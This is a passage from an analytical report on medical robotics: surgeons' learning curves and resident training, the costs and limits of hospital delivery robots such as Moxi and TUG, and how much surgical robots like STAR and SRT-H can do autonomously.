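| Robotic removal of the right side of the colon | 15–25 | Often operating time |
| Robotic rectal surgery | 25–36 | Often operating time |
| Laparoscopic rectal surgery | 50–90 | Operating time, conversions, quality of the specimen |
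| Robotic liver surgery | about 65 | Operating time, difficulty, blood loss, complications |

Estimates of the learning curve are longer for gallbladder removal than for liver surgery mostly because the studies measure different things, not because gallbladder removal is harder. Researchers can time every operation, so a few dozen cases can show when a surgeon has stopped getting faster. A bile duct injury happens once in several hundred operations, so no single surgeon's record can show when the risk has levelled off. *Comparative Analysis of Learning Curves in Robotic Versus Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* includes robotic series of 55, 100 and 245 operations, each by one surgeon. A surgeon whose injury rate matched the Medicare average for laparoscopy would cause, on average, about half an injury in 245 operations.

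So a surgeon can seem fully trained, judging by operating time, while still being more likely to make a rare, serious mistake. The 20-case early learning curve in the English guidance has the same problem. Twenty cases are enough to show whether a surgeon is slow or often has to convert to open surgery, but not whether the surgeon cuts the wrong duct once in 150 patients.

In the table, the robot appears quicker to learn than laparoscopy for rectal surgery, which is plausible given its wristed instruments. Chuchulo and Ali (2023), in *Is Robotic-Assisted Surgery Better?*, write that the robot generally lets surgeons without a fellowship in keyhole surgery do complex keyhole operations. However, many surgeons who learn the robot have already done the operation laparoscopically, and that experience helps. A consensus statement cited in the medicolegal review found that laparoscopic experience,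 simulation and structured supervision together cut the learning curve for selected procedures from more than 150 cases to as few as 12 to 15.

### Trainees who watch

These figures are all for qualified surgeons. Residents, the doctors in specialist training after medical school, have a different problem, because the robot removes much of the work they used to learn from.

Open surgery usually needs four hands. A resident makes the first cut, holds tissue aside and suctions blood while the senior surgeon does the main part, then closes the wound after the senior surgeon leaves. Over the years the resident takes on more. With a da Vinci robot, one surgeon controls all the arms and doesn't need a second pair of hands inside the patient. Letting the resident take the controls slows the operation and keeps the patient under anaesthetic longer, so the senior surgeon has reasons to refuse.

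Matthew Beane, a researcher at the University of California, Santa Barbara, spent two years studying what this did to training. Beane watched 94 operations, totaling 478 hours, at five hospitals, then interviewed senior surgeons and residents at 13 leading teaching hospitals. In *Today's Robotic Surgery Turns Surgical Trainees Into Spectators* (2022), Beane reports that residents mostly became optional assistants who usually just watched, even with a second console. Beane told UC Santa Barbara that residents got ten to twenty times less practice. One resident, quoted by Medical Xpress (2018), said that when control of the robot is taken away, "you're just left to think about exactly what you did wrong", whereas in open surgery "you're still working."

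A minority of residents became competent anyway, by going against the norms of medical training. Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2018) calls this shadow learning. Some residents specialised in robotics early, sometimes in medical school, and neglected the rest of surgery. Some practised on simulators at night, when the operating rooms were empty, or studied recordings; one watched the same hour-long video about 200 times. Others found places where they could operate with little supervision, for example under a star surgeon running several operations at once.

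The rest also qualified, and could legally do robotic surgery from their first day in a job. Beane did not measure their patients' outcomes, but suggests that senior surgeons' better results may hide the junior surgeons' weaker ones, or that the junior surgeons may be learning quickly on their first patients.

### What has changed since

Later evidence is more encouraging, though thin. *Residents underestimate their robotic performance* (Yoder, Elson and colleagues, 2024) measured residents' share of console time from robot records at one Cincinnati hospital group in the first half of 2022. In the median case, the resident had 51% to 75% of the console time, though residents had guessed 26% to 50%. Green, a surgeon at the University of California, San Francisco, cites an earlier study in which residents sat at the console only 21% of the time.

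The Cincinnati figures cover 66 operations, and senior residents did 58 of them. Junior residents did less than a quarter of a case. The study used the robot's time records to measure each trainee's share of the work, which overstates the share of a slow trainee. It counted only operations with two consoles, so its results come from a hospital that had already bought the equipment for teaching.

With two consoles, the senior surgeon can hand over some or all of the robot's arms and take them back within seconds. *Overview of dual console robotic training for surgical residents* (Rahul, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found 12 studies of this arrangement. In one study of 126 hysterectomies, gynaecology fellows spent about 26 more minutes at the controls with a second console, after adjustment. Complications occurred in 5 of 49 operations with two consoles and 4 of 77 with one, too few to show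 whether the extra teaching carried a risk. The only randomised trial tested 40 medical students on tying knots and found no difference in speed.

Rahul and colleagues conclude that dual consoles improve training without harming patients. The claim about training is reasonable, since trainees clearly get more time, but the claim about patient safety rests mostly on small studies at single hospitals. Cost is the main obstacle, because a second console is expensive and brings in no extra patients.

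Simulators are now widely available, but in about 2021 Beane found that most hospitals required residents to spend only about four hours a year on one. At that rate a resident would need seven and a half years to reach the 30 hours that RCS England recommends, and an American surgical residency lasts at least five years. Skills also fade. In *Balancing the scales*, a 2026 follow-up of a robotic course, 9 of the 19 residents who replied said that their skill had declined since the course, mostly because they did too few robotic operations.

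Robotic operations are easy to record because the surgeon already works from a camera image. RCS England recommends that surgeons submit videos of their operations when they apply to work alone, which lets a committee judge technique as well as count cases. Videos are less useful for learning to recover from mistakes. Beane found that many public videos showed operations in which nothing went wrong, and senior surgeons made the same complaint about simulators. Engineers also use surgical video to train robots, and that training may lack examples of recovering from mistakes.

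Formal courses are spreading. In a 2019 survey cited by Yoder and colleagues, 68% of American general surgery programmes had a robotic curriculum. Stanford Surgery's *General Surgery Premieres New Robotic Surgery Curriculum* (2025) describes one in which residents must finish online modules, simulator work and bedside assisting before they sit at a live console. According to Srivastava and Fox's *Review Committee for Surgery Update* (2026), the body that accredits American residencies now asks residents whether their programme has prepared them to do robotic procedures. The question, which is asked separately for laparoscopic procedures, measures residents' confidence.

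### Losing the older skills

A surgeon who uses a robot still needs to know how to operate without it. If an instrument tears a large vein, the team has to detach the robot's arms quickly, and the surgeon has to open the abdomen and stop the bleeding by hand. Beane argues that residents who specialise in robotics too early will not be ready for this.

Robotic surgery also gives trainees less practice with other techniques. Fewer operations are converted to open surgery, which is good for patients but gives trainees fewer chances to learn how to convert. Mukadam and colleagues raise the same concern about laparoscopic skill, since residents now often start their console training on gallbladder removals, long a standard operation for learning laparoscopy.

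The best numbers on trainees' falling exposure to open surgery come from gynaecology. *Case Log Trends of Graduating Obstetrics and Gynecology Residents* reports that American residents did about as many hysterectomies in 2024 as in 2018, but fewer were open or vaginal and more were keyhole. Robots explain only part of the shift, because laparoscopy without a robot was also growing and the number of trainees was rising. In an Irish survey cited in *Evaluation of robotic exposure among gynecological surgeons*, trainees' confidence in doing abdominal and vaginal hysterectomies fell between 2014 and 2021.

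These figures show that trainees do fewer of the older operations and feel less sure of them, but not that patients have been harmed when surgeons had to switch from robotic to open surgery. Such emergencies are rare, so researchers would need records from many hospitals to study them. RCS England says trainees should learn to do each operation whatever the tool, so a training programme that used to teach one or two methods would have to find time for two or three.

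### Did training slow the robots down?

The time needed to master the robot mostly did not slow its spread in the United States. In the Michigan study by Sheetz, Claflin and Dimick, the share of surgeons doing robotic general surgery rose from 8.7% in 2012 to 35.1% in 2018. At hospitals that started robotic surgery during those years, the robot's share of general operations rose from 3.1% in the first year to 13.1% in the fourth. Surgeons could largely use the robot for any operation they chose. If hospitals had held surgeons to the gallbladder study's standard of 300 operations, robotic gallbladder removal could hardly have spread, because surgeons can only gain that experience by operating before they meet the standard.

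Mullens and colleagues suspect that some surgeons may even have used the operation as a practice case to get through credentialing. The number of operations grew faster than surgeons' skill, and patients bore some of the consequences while surgeons learned.

In Britain, some specialties have few or no surgeons qualified to supervise robotic operations, so hospitals invite proctors from Europe or the United States. These visitors may currently give advice but may not legally take over an operation that goes wrong. RCS England calls this one of the major factors in the slow growth of robotic surgery in the UK, and wants the General Medical Council, which licenses doctors, to offer visiting proctors temporary registration. In the same guidance, it also attributes the slow growth to the price of the robots and patchy access to them. American hospitals had more money to spend, so comparing the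 two countries doesn't show how much each factor matters.

The NHS aims to increase robotic operations from 70,000 in 2023/24 to 500,000 in 2035, and a rough calculation suggests how much supervision that will take. If each surgeon does 50 a year, the number of robotic surgeons has to grow from 1,400 to 10,000. If each of the 8,600 new surgeons does ten operations under a proctor, that makes 86,000 supervised operations, or about 7,800 a year. *Scaling robotic surgery*, a 2025 study of ten expert colorectal surgeons who teach robotic surgery, found that six of them supervised more than 20 cases a year. At 20 each, the NHS would need about 390 proctors.

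That looks manageable for a service with 1,400 robotic surgeons, but a proctor has to come from the same specialty, and British robotic surgery developed mainly around prostate operations. The shortage of proctors will be worst at the start, in specialties such as general surgery that have the most operations to move to the robot. Surgeons will also take longer to gain experience than to qualify. One who qualifies on the robot in 2030 and does 50 operations a year will have done about 250 by the target date, which is short of 300 even if all of them are gallbladder removals.

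## Why are there so few delivery robots in hospitals?

At the start of 2026 about 100 Moxi robots, made by Diligent Robotics of Austin, Texas, were carrying medicines and samples in just over 25 American hospitals. That is fewer than one in 200 of the country's roughly 6,000 hospitals. Even so, Diligent Robotics (2026) calls its fleet one of the largest of its kind, meaning robots with an arm that work alongside hospital staff.

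Hospital delivery robots are older than the da Vinci surgical robot. According to the review *Advances in the Application of AI Robots in Critical Care*, a robot called HelpMate was carrying meals, supplies and laboratory samples as early as the 1980s, using a stored map and some ability to avoid obstacles. Delivery robots have had about forty years to spread, so their being new can't explain why there are so few.

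### A delivery from start to finish

If a patient on the fourth floor needs an antibiotic from the basement pharmacy, a nurse sends the order, and pharmacy staff have to prepare the drug, call a robot and load it. With TUG, a self-driving cart made by the American company Aethon, they also enter the sequence of stops, according to the review *Use of Robots in Critical Care*. They then lock the drawer, and the robot sets off.

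In the corridor, a delivery robot meets beds, visitors, cleaners and parked equipment. Stopping for an obstacle is easy, but a robot that stops for everything blocks the corridor. *Scalable and heterogenous mobile robot fleet-based task automation in crowded hospital environments*, a report on a field test, says that a hospital robot also has to predict where people are going, share jobs with other robots and interact with staff, patients and visitors in ways they understand. Andrea Thomaz, who runs Diligent, admits that the first Moxi "often had to move conservatively".

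To use a lift, a robot has to call it, detect its arrival, check for room, get in, choose a floor and get out before the doors close. Porters moving patients on trolleys go first, so the robot may have to let several lifts pass. Ward doors are another obstacle because they are often locked to protect patients and drugs, and open only with a staff badge.

When a delivery robot reaches the ward, a nurse has to notice it, unlock the drawer and put the medicine away. If everyone is busy, the robot waits and the medicine arrives no sooner than if a porter had brought it. The TUG robots in *Use of Robots in Critical Care* did not carry controlled drugs or medicines needed immediately, so the hospital still needed staff who were free to deliver those.

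A robot can also get stuck, for example because someone has left a bed in its way or because it has lost track of its position or lost its network connection. Someone then has to help, remotely or in person. Diligent says its newest model gets out of more of these situations alone and can finish a job without Wi-Fi. Serve Robotics, which now owns Diligent, acknowledges in its annual report (*Form 10-K*) that all automated delivery robots still need some human work, such as loading, unloading, maintenance and remote supervision.

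### Guided carts, self-navigating carts and robots with arms

Engineers have built three main designs, which differ in how they find their way and in how they get through lifts and doors.

| Design | How it finds its way | Lifts and doors | Typical load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided cart | Fixed routes | The building opens them, or the cart has its own | Meals, linen, waste |
| Self-navigating cart, such as TUG | Stored map, with detours around obstacles | The building opens them on a signal from the cart | Medicines, samples, supplies |
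| Mobile manipulator, such as Moxi | Stored map, with detours around obstacles | The robot uses an arm and a staff badge | Medicines, samples, light equipment |

Guided carts suit heavy loads that leave at the same time every day. Swisslog's TransCar drives under a trolley, lifts it and carries it away. Hospitals often run such carts through basement corridors and service lifts that visitors don't use. Architects can plan these routes into a new hospital, but an old one may have no spare lift.

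Chinese makers sell lighter machines that also keep to set routes. *Impact of smart and digital transformation on pharmacy intravenous admixture services* describes one, the Zhisaila C2, at a large Chinese hospital. It has four 75-litre boxes, each for a different department, and travels at up to two metres a second, faster than most people walk. Pharmacy staff pack the infusion bags by ward, load the boxes and choose the destinations on a screen. Support workers with carts had made the deliveries, but there were too few of them and they sometimes picked up the wrong items. The hospital brought in the robots after its second phase opened, and they took over a substantial part of the deliveries.

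TUG, like HelpMate before it, can drive around obstacles, so it can share ordinary corridors with people. It has no arm, however, so it needs lifts and doors that respond to electronic signals. An old hospital may have lifts from several manufacturers, and it has to arrange a connection for each one before the robot can reach every floor. Even so, hundreds of hospitals were using TUG by 2022, far more than were using Moxi.

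Moxi's arm is a way to avoid the building work. Wessling (2026) reports in *Serve Robotics to acquire hospital logistics provider Diligent Robotics* that the robot can use its arm to open doors and operate lifts, and Diligent says that hospitals need no alterations. But the arm is an extra mechanism that has to work many times a day. If a round trip involves eight actions with the arm, such as pressing a lift button or touching a badge to a reader, and each succeeds 99% of the time, about one trip in 13 will have a failure. At 99.9%, it will be about one in 125. The robot can try again after a miss, so not every failure strands it, but an arm that works nearly every time may still need frequent help.

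Connecting a robot to lifts and doors also creates a security risk. In April 2022 Cynerio, a company that protects hospital networks, disclosed five flaws in the server that controls TUG robots, the worst of which scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity. An attacker on the network could have driven the robots, looked through their cameras and interfered with deliveries, doors and lifts. Aethon issued fixes. A hospital that buys a delivery robot therefore also takes on a computer system that its security staff have to check and update.

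All three designs compete with pneumatic tubes, which most large hospitals already have and which Swisslog also sells. The tubes blow small capsules of drugs and blood samples through the walls in a minute or two, without using the corridors or lifts. They can't carry a meal trolley or a large infusion bag, and some samples don't travel well in them, but they carry much of the light, urgent traffic that would otherwise suit a robot.

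### Moxi's first five years

Thomaz and Vivian Chu founded Diligent in 2017 and raised more than $75 million, according to Alliance of CEOs, an association of company executives. In January 2026 Serve Robotics, which makes pavement robots that deliver restaurant food, agreed to buy the company for $29 million, plus up to $5.3 million if Diligent met certain targets. Fintool (2026), a financial data service, reports that Serve paid about $19 million in cash at closing as an adjustment for debt and issued only 32,835 shares. If so, about two thirds of the price went towards debt, and the investors probably recovered little.

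By then the robots had completed 1.25 million deliveries, according to *Welcoming Diligent Robotics*, an announcement by Serve's chief executive, Kashani. Wessling gives the same number but calls them tasks. The difference affects any cost estimate, because a trip with three stops might count as one delivery or three.

Growth since the sale has been slow. Serve Robotics (2026) reported seven multi-year contract extensions and two new hospitals in the first half of the year. The extensions are a good sign, since hospitals that had used the robots chose to keep paying for them. But Serve did not report how many contracts ended, and Diligent still gave its total as "over 25" hospitals in August. Two new hospitals in six months is growth of about 15% a year. At that rate, Moxi would take more than twenty years to reach a tenth of American hospitals.

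Part of the reason is that the robots were not ready to be deployed in large numbers, judging by their maker's own account. In Serve Robotics' *Q2 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Kashani told investors that a robot company first makes its machine work, then proves it with paying customers, and then makes the hardware cheaper and more reliable so that it can expand quickly. Kashani said Diligent was at this third stage.

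Diligent also depended on another company, Fetch Robotics, for the first Moxi's mobile base. Zebra Technologies bought Fetch for $290 million in 2021. The Robot Report's *Five years of operation shape Diligent Robotics rollout of Moxi 2.0* (2026) says that Zebra began winding down that business in late 2025 and that the AI company Skild AI bought it in April 2026. Hospitals keep equipment for many years, so uncertainty about who will supply parts is a reason to hesitate. Diligent designed Moxi 2.0 to work with the Fetch base or a different one.

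That model, Moxi 2.0, began reaching hospitals in August 2026. Diligent says it interprets its surroundings 10 to 15 times faster than the old one and can work up to 18 hours a day, in stretches of up to nine hours. It also uses a "world model", a program trained on data from the robots' earlier work, which the company plans to keep improving as the fleet gathers more data. These changes address the slow driving and the need for help, but Diligent has not published how long the new robot's deliveries take or what share it completes without help.

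Better robots may also not be enough if demand is weak. Serve increased its pavement fleet from about 100 to more than 2,000 robots in 2025, but an average of only 792 robots, including its hospital robots, made deliveries each day in the second quarter of 2026. Serve then cut its 2026 revenue forecast from $26 million to between $9 million and $10 million, mainly because it no longer expected Uber Eats orders to grow.

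### What a delivery costs

Serve Robotics has said that each Moxi hospital brings in $200,000 to $400,000 a year in sales. About 100 robots are in use across some 25 hospitals, an average of four each, so the price is roughly $50,000 to $100,000 per robot a year. On its 2025 results call, Serve supported this estimate by forecasting roughly $7 million in revenue from Diligent in 2026, or about $70,000 per robot.

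The price of a delivery is the yearly price of a robot multiplied by its years of service and divided by the deliveries it has made in that time:

price per delivery = (R × T) / D

Here R is the yearly price, D is the average number of deliveries per robot (1.25 million divided by 100, or 12,500) and T is the average time in service. Diligent has not published T. The company has operated in hospitals for five years, but it added robots along the way, so T must be less than five years. The table assumes two, three or four years.

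| Average service (assumed) | Deliveries per robot per day | Price per delivery | Price per staff hour saved, at 24 minutes a delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 17 | $8–16 | $20–40 |
| 3 years | 11 | $12–24 | $30–60 |
| 4 years | 9 | $16–32 | $40–80 |

The last column uses a figure from a customer, Children's Hospital Los Angeles. In Diligent's announcement, the hospital says its three Moxi robots have made more than 40,000 deliveries and saved staff more than 16,000 hours, which works out to about 24 minutes per delivery.

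American registered nurses earn about $45 an hour before benefits, and pharmacy technicians and porters about $20. With three years of service, a Moxi is worth its price if each delivery does save a nurse 24 minutes, but it costs more than it saves if it replaces a technician or porter. If a delivery saves only 12 minutes, the price of each hour saved doubles to between $60 and $120, more than a nurse's pay.

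Keeping the robots busier would help more than anything else. Eleven deliveries in an 18-hour day is about one every hour and a half. A robot that made one every half hour would make 36 a day, and at the same yearly price each delivery would cost about $4 to $8. Whether a hospital can find 36 suitable deliveries a day for each robot depends on its layout and on how many drugs and samples already go by tube. At least one customer was still finding more work for its robots in 2026. Children's Hospital Los Angeles says use of its robots grew by more than 10% in the second quarter.

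These are the prices hospitals pay, and the maker's costs may be higher. Serve as a whole spent $12 million in the second quarter to produce $3.2 million of revenue. The company says its hospital business has better margins than the rest but does not publish them. If Diligent is on course for its $7 million, about 100 hospital robots bring in more than half of Serve's revenue, and the rest comes from software, advertising and deliveries by a much larger pavement fleet. Hospitals evidently pay much more for a delivery robot's work than restaurants do, so low prices do not explain why there are so few robots in hospitals.

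### Do the robots save staff time?

The evidence that Moxi saves hours of work comes from its maker, Diligent, and its customers. The 24 minutes is the hospital's estimate of the time a staff member would otherwise have spent, and Diligent's announcement does not explain how the hospital measured it. The estimate might assume that every delivery replaces a separate walk to the pharmacy, but nurses often collect several things at once or ask a colleague who is already going.

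Independent observation suggests that few of the trips nurses make are that long. *Potential of Assistive Robots in Clinical Nursing* (Sommer, Kasbauer and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,830 transports observed over seven days at two rural clinics in Bavaria. Nurses carried 77% by hand, and most took less than a minute. For a trip that short, ordering and unloading a robot would take longer than walking.

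The two figures can both be right, because walking from the ward to a distant pharmacy in a large Los Angeles hospital is a different job from fetching a dressing from a cupboard in a small Bavarian clinic. But together they suggest a limited market, since robots are useful for long trips and most trips are short. Porters, whose time costs less than nurses', already make many of the long ones.

The clearest measurements are of TUG. *Use of Robots in Critical Care* covers a study in which the average time between the pharmacy receiving an order and the drug leaving fell by 29.6%. Technicians spent 7.2 fewer hours on deliveries and used the time for other pharmacy work, and the estimated saving was $14,100 a year. Wages and prices have risen since, but even twice that saving would cover only about half of the lowest cost estimate for a Moxi.

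Nurses liked the robots' reliability but complained that they now had to sort and store the medicines, which technicians had done when delivering in person. The pharmacy's saving therefore came partly from moving work to the ward, where time is scarcer. People who make deliveries also do small tasks at each end that tend to go unnoticed until they stop coming. The study also recorded periods when faults in the power supply or the carts put the robots out of use.

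A robot that works on the ward itself has other problems. *An Assessment of an Inpatient Robotic Nurse Assistant* reports on a patient survey and group discussions with nurses about a robot that could fetch items and measure vital signs such as blood pressure. Patients waited a long time because the robot moved slowly by design and sometimes needed several attempts. Nurses accepted the delay for simple errands but were warier about medicines. They also had to give the robot each task, which took up some of the time it was meant to free.

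Larger estimates of what robots could do exist, but they do not measure savings. *Nursing Robots Can Reduce Nursing Workload in General Adult Wards* recorded the care of 7,073 patients on 72 wards in six hospitals. Direct nursing took an average of 2.32 hours per patient per day, and 1.44 of those hours (62%) went on 26 tasks that the researchers judged a nursing robot could take over. The nursing times were recorded on real wards, but the 62% assumes a robot that could perform all 26 tasks. TUG and Moxi carry things, which is a small part of such a list. The title's "can reduce" therefore refers to what is possible, and hospitals should not use the 62% to plan staffing.

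Nurses' attitudes do not seem to be the main obstacle. *Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration* cites research in which nurses welcomed robots as a way to lighten their workload and make up for staff shortages. The study adds that hospitals still know too little about why robots that work in trials fail to become part of routine care.

### Robots and staffing in Japanese nursing homes

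Some of the best evidence on robots and staffing comes from Japan, where nursing homes use robots to lift residents, help them move about and monitor them at night. The economists Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka studied how robots affected the number of staff. Simply comparing homes with and without robots would be misleading, because a home may buy robots because it is short of workers, and the robots would then appear to have caused the shortage.

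The economists used regional differences in subsidies for buying robots as an instrumental variable, the method that Kalata and colleagues applied to gallbladder removal. Nursing homes in regions with larger subsidies were more likely to have robots, regardless of their staffing problems. The method fails if those regions also helped nursing homes in other ways, such as with money for recruitment.

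Nursing homes that adopted robots employed more care workers and nurses, mostly on flexible contracts, and had less trouble keeping staff. The monthly pay of regular nurses fell, which may reflect a lighter workload. This evidence suggests that robots in care work have supplemented staff instead of replacing them.

Lifting residents injures carers and drives some of them out of the job, while carrying a bag of antibiotics is only a nuisance, so a delivery robot would probably do less than a lifting robot to keep nurses from leaving. If delivery robots work as the Japanese robots did, nurses will have more time for patients and perhaps an easier working day, but the hospital's wage bill will not fall by enough to cover the $50,000 to $100,000 a year that each robot costs.

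## How much of an operation can a robot do without a surgeon's hands?

Some commercial robots can mill a thigh bone, wash away part of a prostate with a jet of water or harvest hair follicles while the doctor only watches. In laboratories, robots have sewn together the cut ends of a pig's bowel and done the clipping and cutting steps of gallbladder removal on organs from dead pigs. In each case, people did some of the work, by approving a plan, preparing the tissue or changing the tools.

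### What the robots on sale do alone

Of the 49 surgical robots that Lee and colleagues found in FDA records up to 2023, 42 move only under a surgeon's continuous control. The table lists the other seven.

| Robot | First FDA clearance | What it does by itself |
|---|---|---|
| ARTAS iX | 2011 | Finds hair follicles, tracks them as the patient moves and harvests them |
| Mona Lisa | 2011 | Proposes where to take prostate samples and positions the needle guide |
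| CorPath GRX | 2012 | Makes preset movements that help a doctor steer a wire through blood vessels |
| TSolution One | 2015 | Mills bone for a knee or hip implant |
| Senhance | 2017 | Moves the camera during keyhole surgery |
| AquaBeam | 2017 | Removes prostate tissue with a water jet, following a map |
| TMINI | 2023 | Corrects for the surgeon's hand movements while the surgeon holds the tool |

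A robot can rank high on the autonomy scale even when a person does the delicate part. Mona Lisa is at Level 3 because it draws up a plan, but the doctor inserts the needle.

Lee and colleagues see a trend towards greater autonomy, but their table of 49 robots gives it little support. Of the 15 robots the FDA first cleared before 2015, three (20%) could do a task alone, compared with four (12%) of the 34 it first cleared from 2015 to 2023. The numbers are small, and the older group includes only robots that received further clearances later, so the fall may not reflect a real decline. But the newest Level 3 robot in the table dates from 2015, before most of the recent progress in AI.

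Only two of the 49 robots had machine learning in their FDA submissions, for jobs such as controlling the camera, measuring distances and lining up images with the patient's body. The makers of three others advertised AI features that did not appear in the FDA summaries. Later robots include Medtronic's Hugo, which a surgeon steers, and Monogram's mBôs, a bone-cutting arm for knee replacements that the FDA cleared in 2025.

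### Cutting bone to a plan

A bone-milling robot works from a CT scan, which software turns into a three-dimensional model. The surgeon uses the model to choose the implant's size and position. In the operating room, the surgeon exposes the bone, holds it still or fixes trackers to it, and touches points on its surface with a probe so that the computer can match the real bone to the model, a step called registration. The robot then mills the planned cavity while the surgeon watches, ready to stop it.

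Robots were doing part of an operation on their own before the da Vinci. ROBODOC, which engineers in California developed with help from IBM, first milled a patient's thigh bone for a hip implant in 1992. German hospitals began using it in the mid-1990s and performed thousands of hip replacements with it. In a German randomised trial published in 2003, surgeons had to stop using the robot and finish by hand in 13 of 74 operations. Hips prepared by the robot also dislocated more often than those prepared by hand, and surgeons found torn hip muscle when they reoperated. Patients sued, and German hospitals stopped using the robot in the early 2000s.

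ROBODOC's plan covered the bone but not the surrounding muscle, where much of the harm occurred. The robot survived in a smaller market. The FDA cleared it in 2008, and TSolution One is its descendant. Most of the knee robots that became popular afterwards, such as Mako, do less on their own because the surgeon guides the cutting tool.

Machines do other pre-planned work on parts of the body that keep their shape. Gumbs and colleagues give the example of radiosurgery, in which a robotic machine delivers a planned dose of radiation to a target in the brain. *AI-driven perioperative risk stratification and complication management in craniomaxillofacial surgery* describes a dental robot for patients whose upper jaw surgeons have rebuilt. The robot plans the position, angle and depth of each implant from a scan, then drills the hole and places the implant itself. An infrared camera tracks small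 movements of the patient's head so the arm can follow them.

### Why soft tissue is harder

A robot can use a marker fixed anywhere on a bone to locate every other point on that bone. Bowel, however, stretches and folds when an instrument pulls on it, so a scan taken before the operation no longer shows where anything lies. Each cut also changes the shape of the remaining tissue.

A robot in keyhole surgery also has less sensing than an orthopaedic robot, which has optical trackers. The keyhole robot has to work out the scene mainly from the video of one endoscope (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026, *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery*). Fat covers the ducts and vessels that matter most, and bleeding or smoke can hide the rest.

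Soft tissue is easier for a robot to operate on when something holds it in place or shows the robot where it is. The prostate is compact, and AquaBeam uses live ultrasound. Blood vessels are easier still, because their walls confine the instrument and the doctor only has to push, pull and twist a wire while watching an X-ray image. Yang, Kang and colleagues expect these procedures to be automated early. They also describe a needle that steered itself through lung tissue to a target. It was usefully accurate in a living body and more accurate than people in tissue outside the body.

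### Sewing a pig's bowel

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), built largely at Johns Hopkins University, has performed one of the harder tasks in abdominal surgery. After cutting out a piece of bowel, a surgeon has to sew the two ends together all the way round, an operation called an anastomosis. If the join leaks, bowel contents spill into the abdomen, which can kill the patient. In *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*, Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022) had STAR do an anastomosis by keyhole surgery.

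STAR views the bowel through an endoscope that combines three-dimensional imaging with near-infrared light, and glowing markers on the tissue show where to sew. A neural network finds the points where the join should start and end, according to *Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery*. The software plans the stitches, a person approves the plan, and the robot sews with a motorised tool.

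The team tested STAR in four living pigs and on bowel outside the body. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* reports that the robot's needle placement, spacing and stitch depth in the pigs were more consistent than those of expert surgeons. But an earlier version of the team's paper, *Breaking Barriers in Robotic Soft Tissue Surgery* (Saeidi, 2021), bases its claim that the robot outperformed experts on the tests outside the body, and says only that the joins in living pigs were of remarkable quality.

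*Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer* reports that in living pigs, STAR placed 66.28% of its stitches correctly at the first attempt, with an average of 0.34 hesitations per stitch. Since about 34% of stitches failed the first time, nearly all of those must have needed just one more try. A second try does modest harm in bowel, where a misplaced needle leaves a small extra hole, but someone still has to watch for stitches that the robot fails to place correctly even after repeated tries.

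STAR also depended on preparation. In *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder*, published by Healthcare in Europe, project leader Axel Krieger compared it to teaching a robot to drive along a carefully mapped route.

### Clips, cuts and corrections

Krieger's next robot learned from examples. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *SRT-H* that the robot completed the clipping and cutting part of a gallbladder removal on all eight pig organs they tested, none of which were used in its training. The report's discussion of safety evidence considers how much eight successes can prove.

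In this part of the operation, the surgeon closes and cuts two small tubes, the duct that drains the gallbladder and the artery that feeds it. The team divided the work into 17 tasks. The robot first grasps the neck of the gallbladder. It then puts three clips on the left tube, cuts between them, and does the same on the right. It backs away after each action.

SRT-H consists of two learned policies, which are programs trained on examples to turn what a robot senses into movements or instructions for movements.

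The high-level policy plans in words. Every three seconds, it uses the five latest endoscope images to produce the next task (such as placing the second clip on the left tube), a yes-or-no flag for whether something has gone wrong, and a corrective instruction (such as moving the right gripper away from the camera).

The low-level policy receives the correction instruction if the flag is on and the task instruction if it is off. It combines that instruction with images from the endoscope and a small camera on each instrument, and outputs about two seconds of movement for the robot's arms.

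Both policies learned by imitation. During training, a policy receives the camera images from each moment of a demonstration and is adjusted until its output matches what the person did next. If all the demonstrations are perfect, the policy's first small error puts it in a situation that no demonstration covered. The person at the controls therefore missed grasps or misaligned a gripper on purpose, then showed how to recover. The recordings of these recoveries taught the policies what to do when the correction flag is on.

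Recovering from errors matters because small failure rates add up. A robot that got each of the 17 tasks right 99% of the time and could not correct itself would finish the whole sequence only about 84% of the time. A whole operation has many more steps than this phase, so a robot with the same error rate would fail more often.

SRT-H corrected itself about six times per operation, according to ZME Science, or roughly once every three tasks. In one recording on the team's project page, *SRT-H* (2025), the clip applier reaches for both tubes and a correction brings it back to one. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the paper, gives the high-level policy's accuracy as 97% for the next task, 95% for the correction flag and 70% for choosing among 18 kinds of correction. The robot could succeed with 70% because a wrong correction does little damage and the policy issues a new instruction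 three seconds later. That works for mistakes the robot can undo, such as a missed grasp, but not for a cut through the wrong tube.

The robot moved less than an expert surgeon, and more smoothly, but took nearly 41% longer. For this comparison, the team altered the instruments to make the motions without clipping or cutting, so that the robot and the surgeon could work on the same organs.

### The work people did for SRT-H

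In their abstract, Kim and colleagues describe the robot as "operating fully autonomously without human intervention". This is true of the movements in the 17 tasks, but people did a good deal of surrounding work. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of that work in its description of the training data.

Before SRT-H started, people dissected the fat and tissue around the two tubes until both were separate and clearly visible. Surgeons call this the critical view of safety, and reaching it is the most dangerous part of the operation because they can mistake the main bile duct for the duct they should cut. The team also excluded about 10% of the organs because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct.

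A third robotic arm held the organ almost upright throughout, a rack supported it from below, and a clamp kept bile from leaking. The organ did not bleed or move with breathing. In one test the team added red dye to imitate blood, and the robot still worked well.

People also loaded the clips and changed the tools while the robot paused. ZME Science wrongly lists tool-switching among the things the robot did. Going by the order of the 17 tasks, each operation needs seven pauses, four to reload a clip and three to swap between clip applier and scissors. A nurse or assistant loads clips and changes tools in an ordinary robotic operation, so SRT-H would not remove the person at the bedside.

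The experiment showed that a learned policy can handle soft tissue of varying shape on da Vinci arms, with ordinary colour cameras and without STAR's glowing markers. It covered a much narrower range of conditions than Krieger suggested when he said the new system was like teaching a robot "to navigate any road, in any condition".

### Where the training data come from

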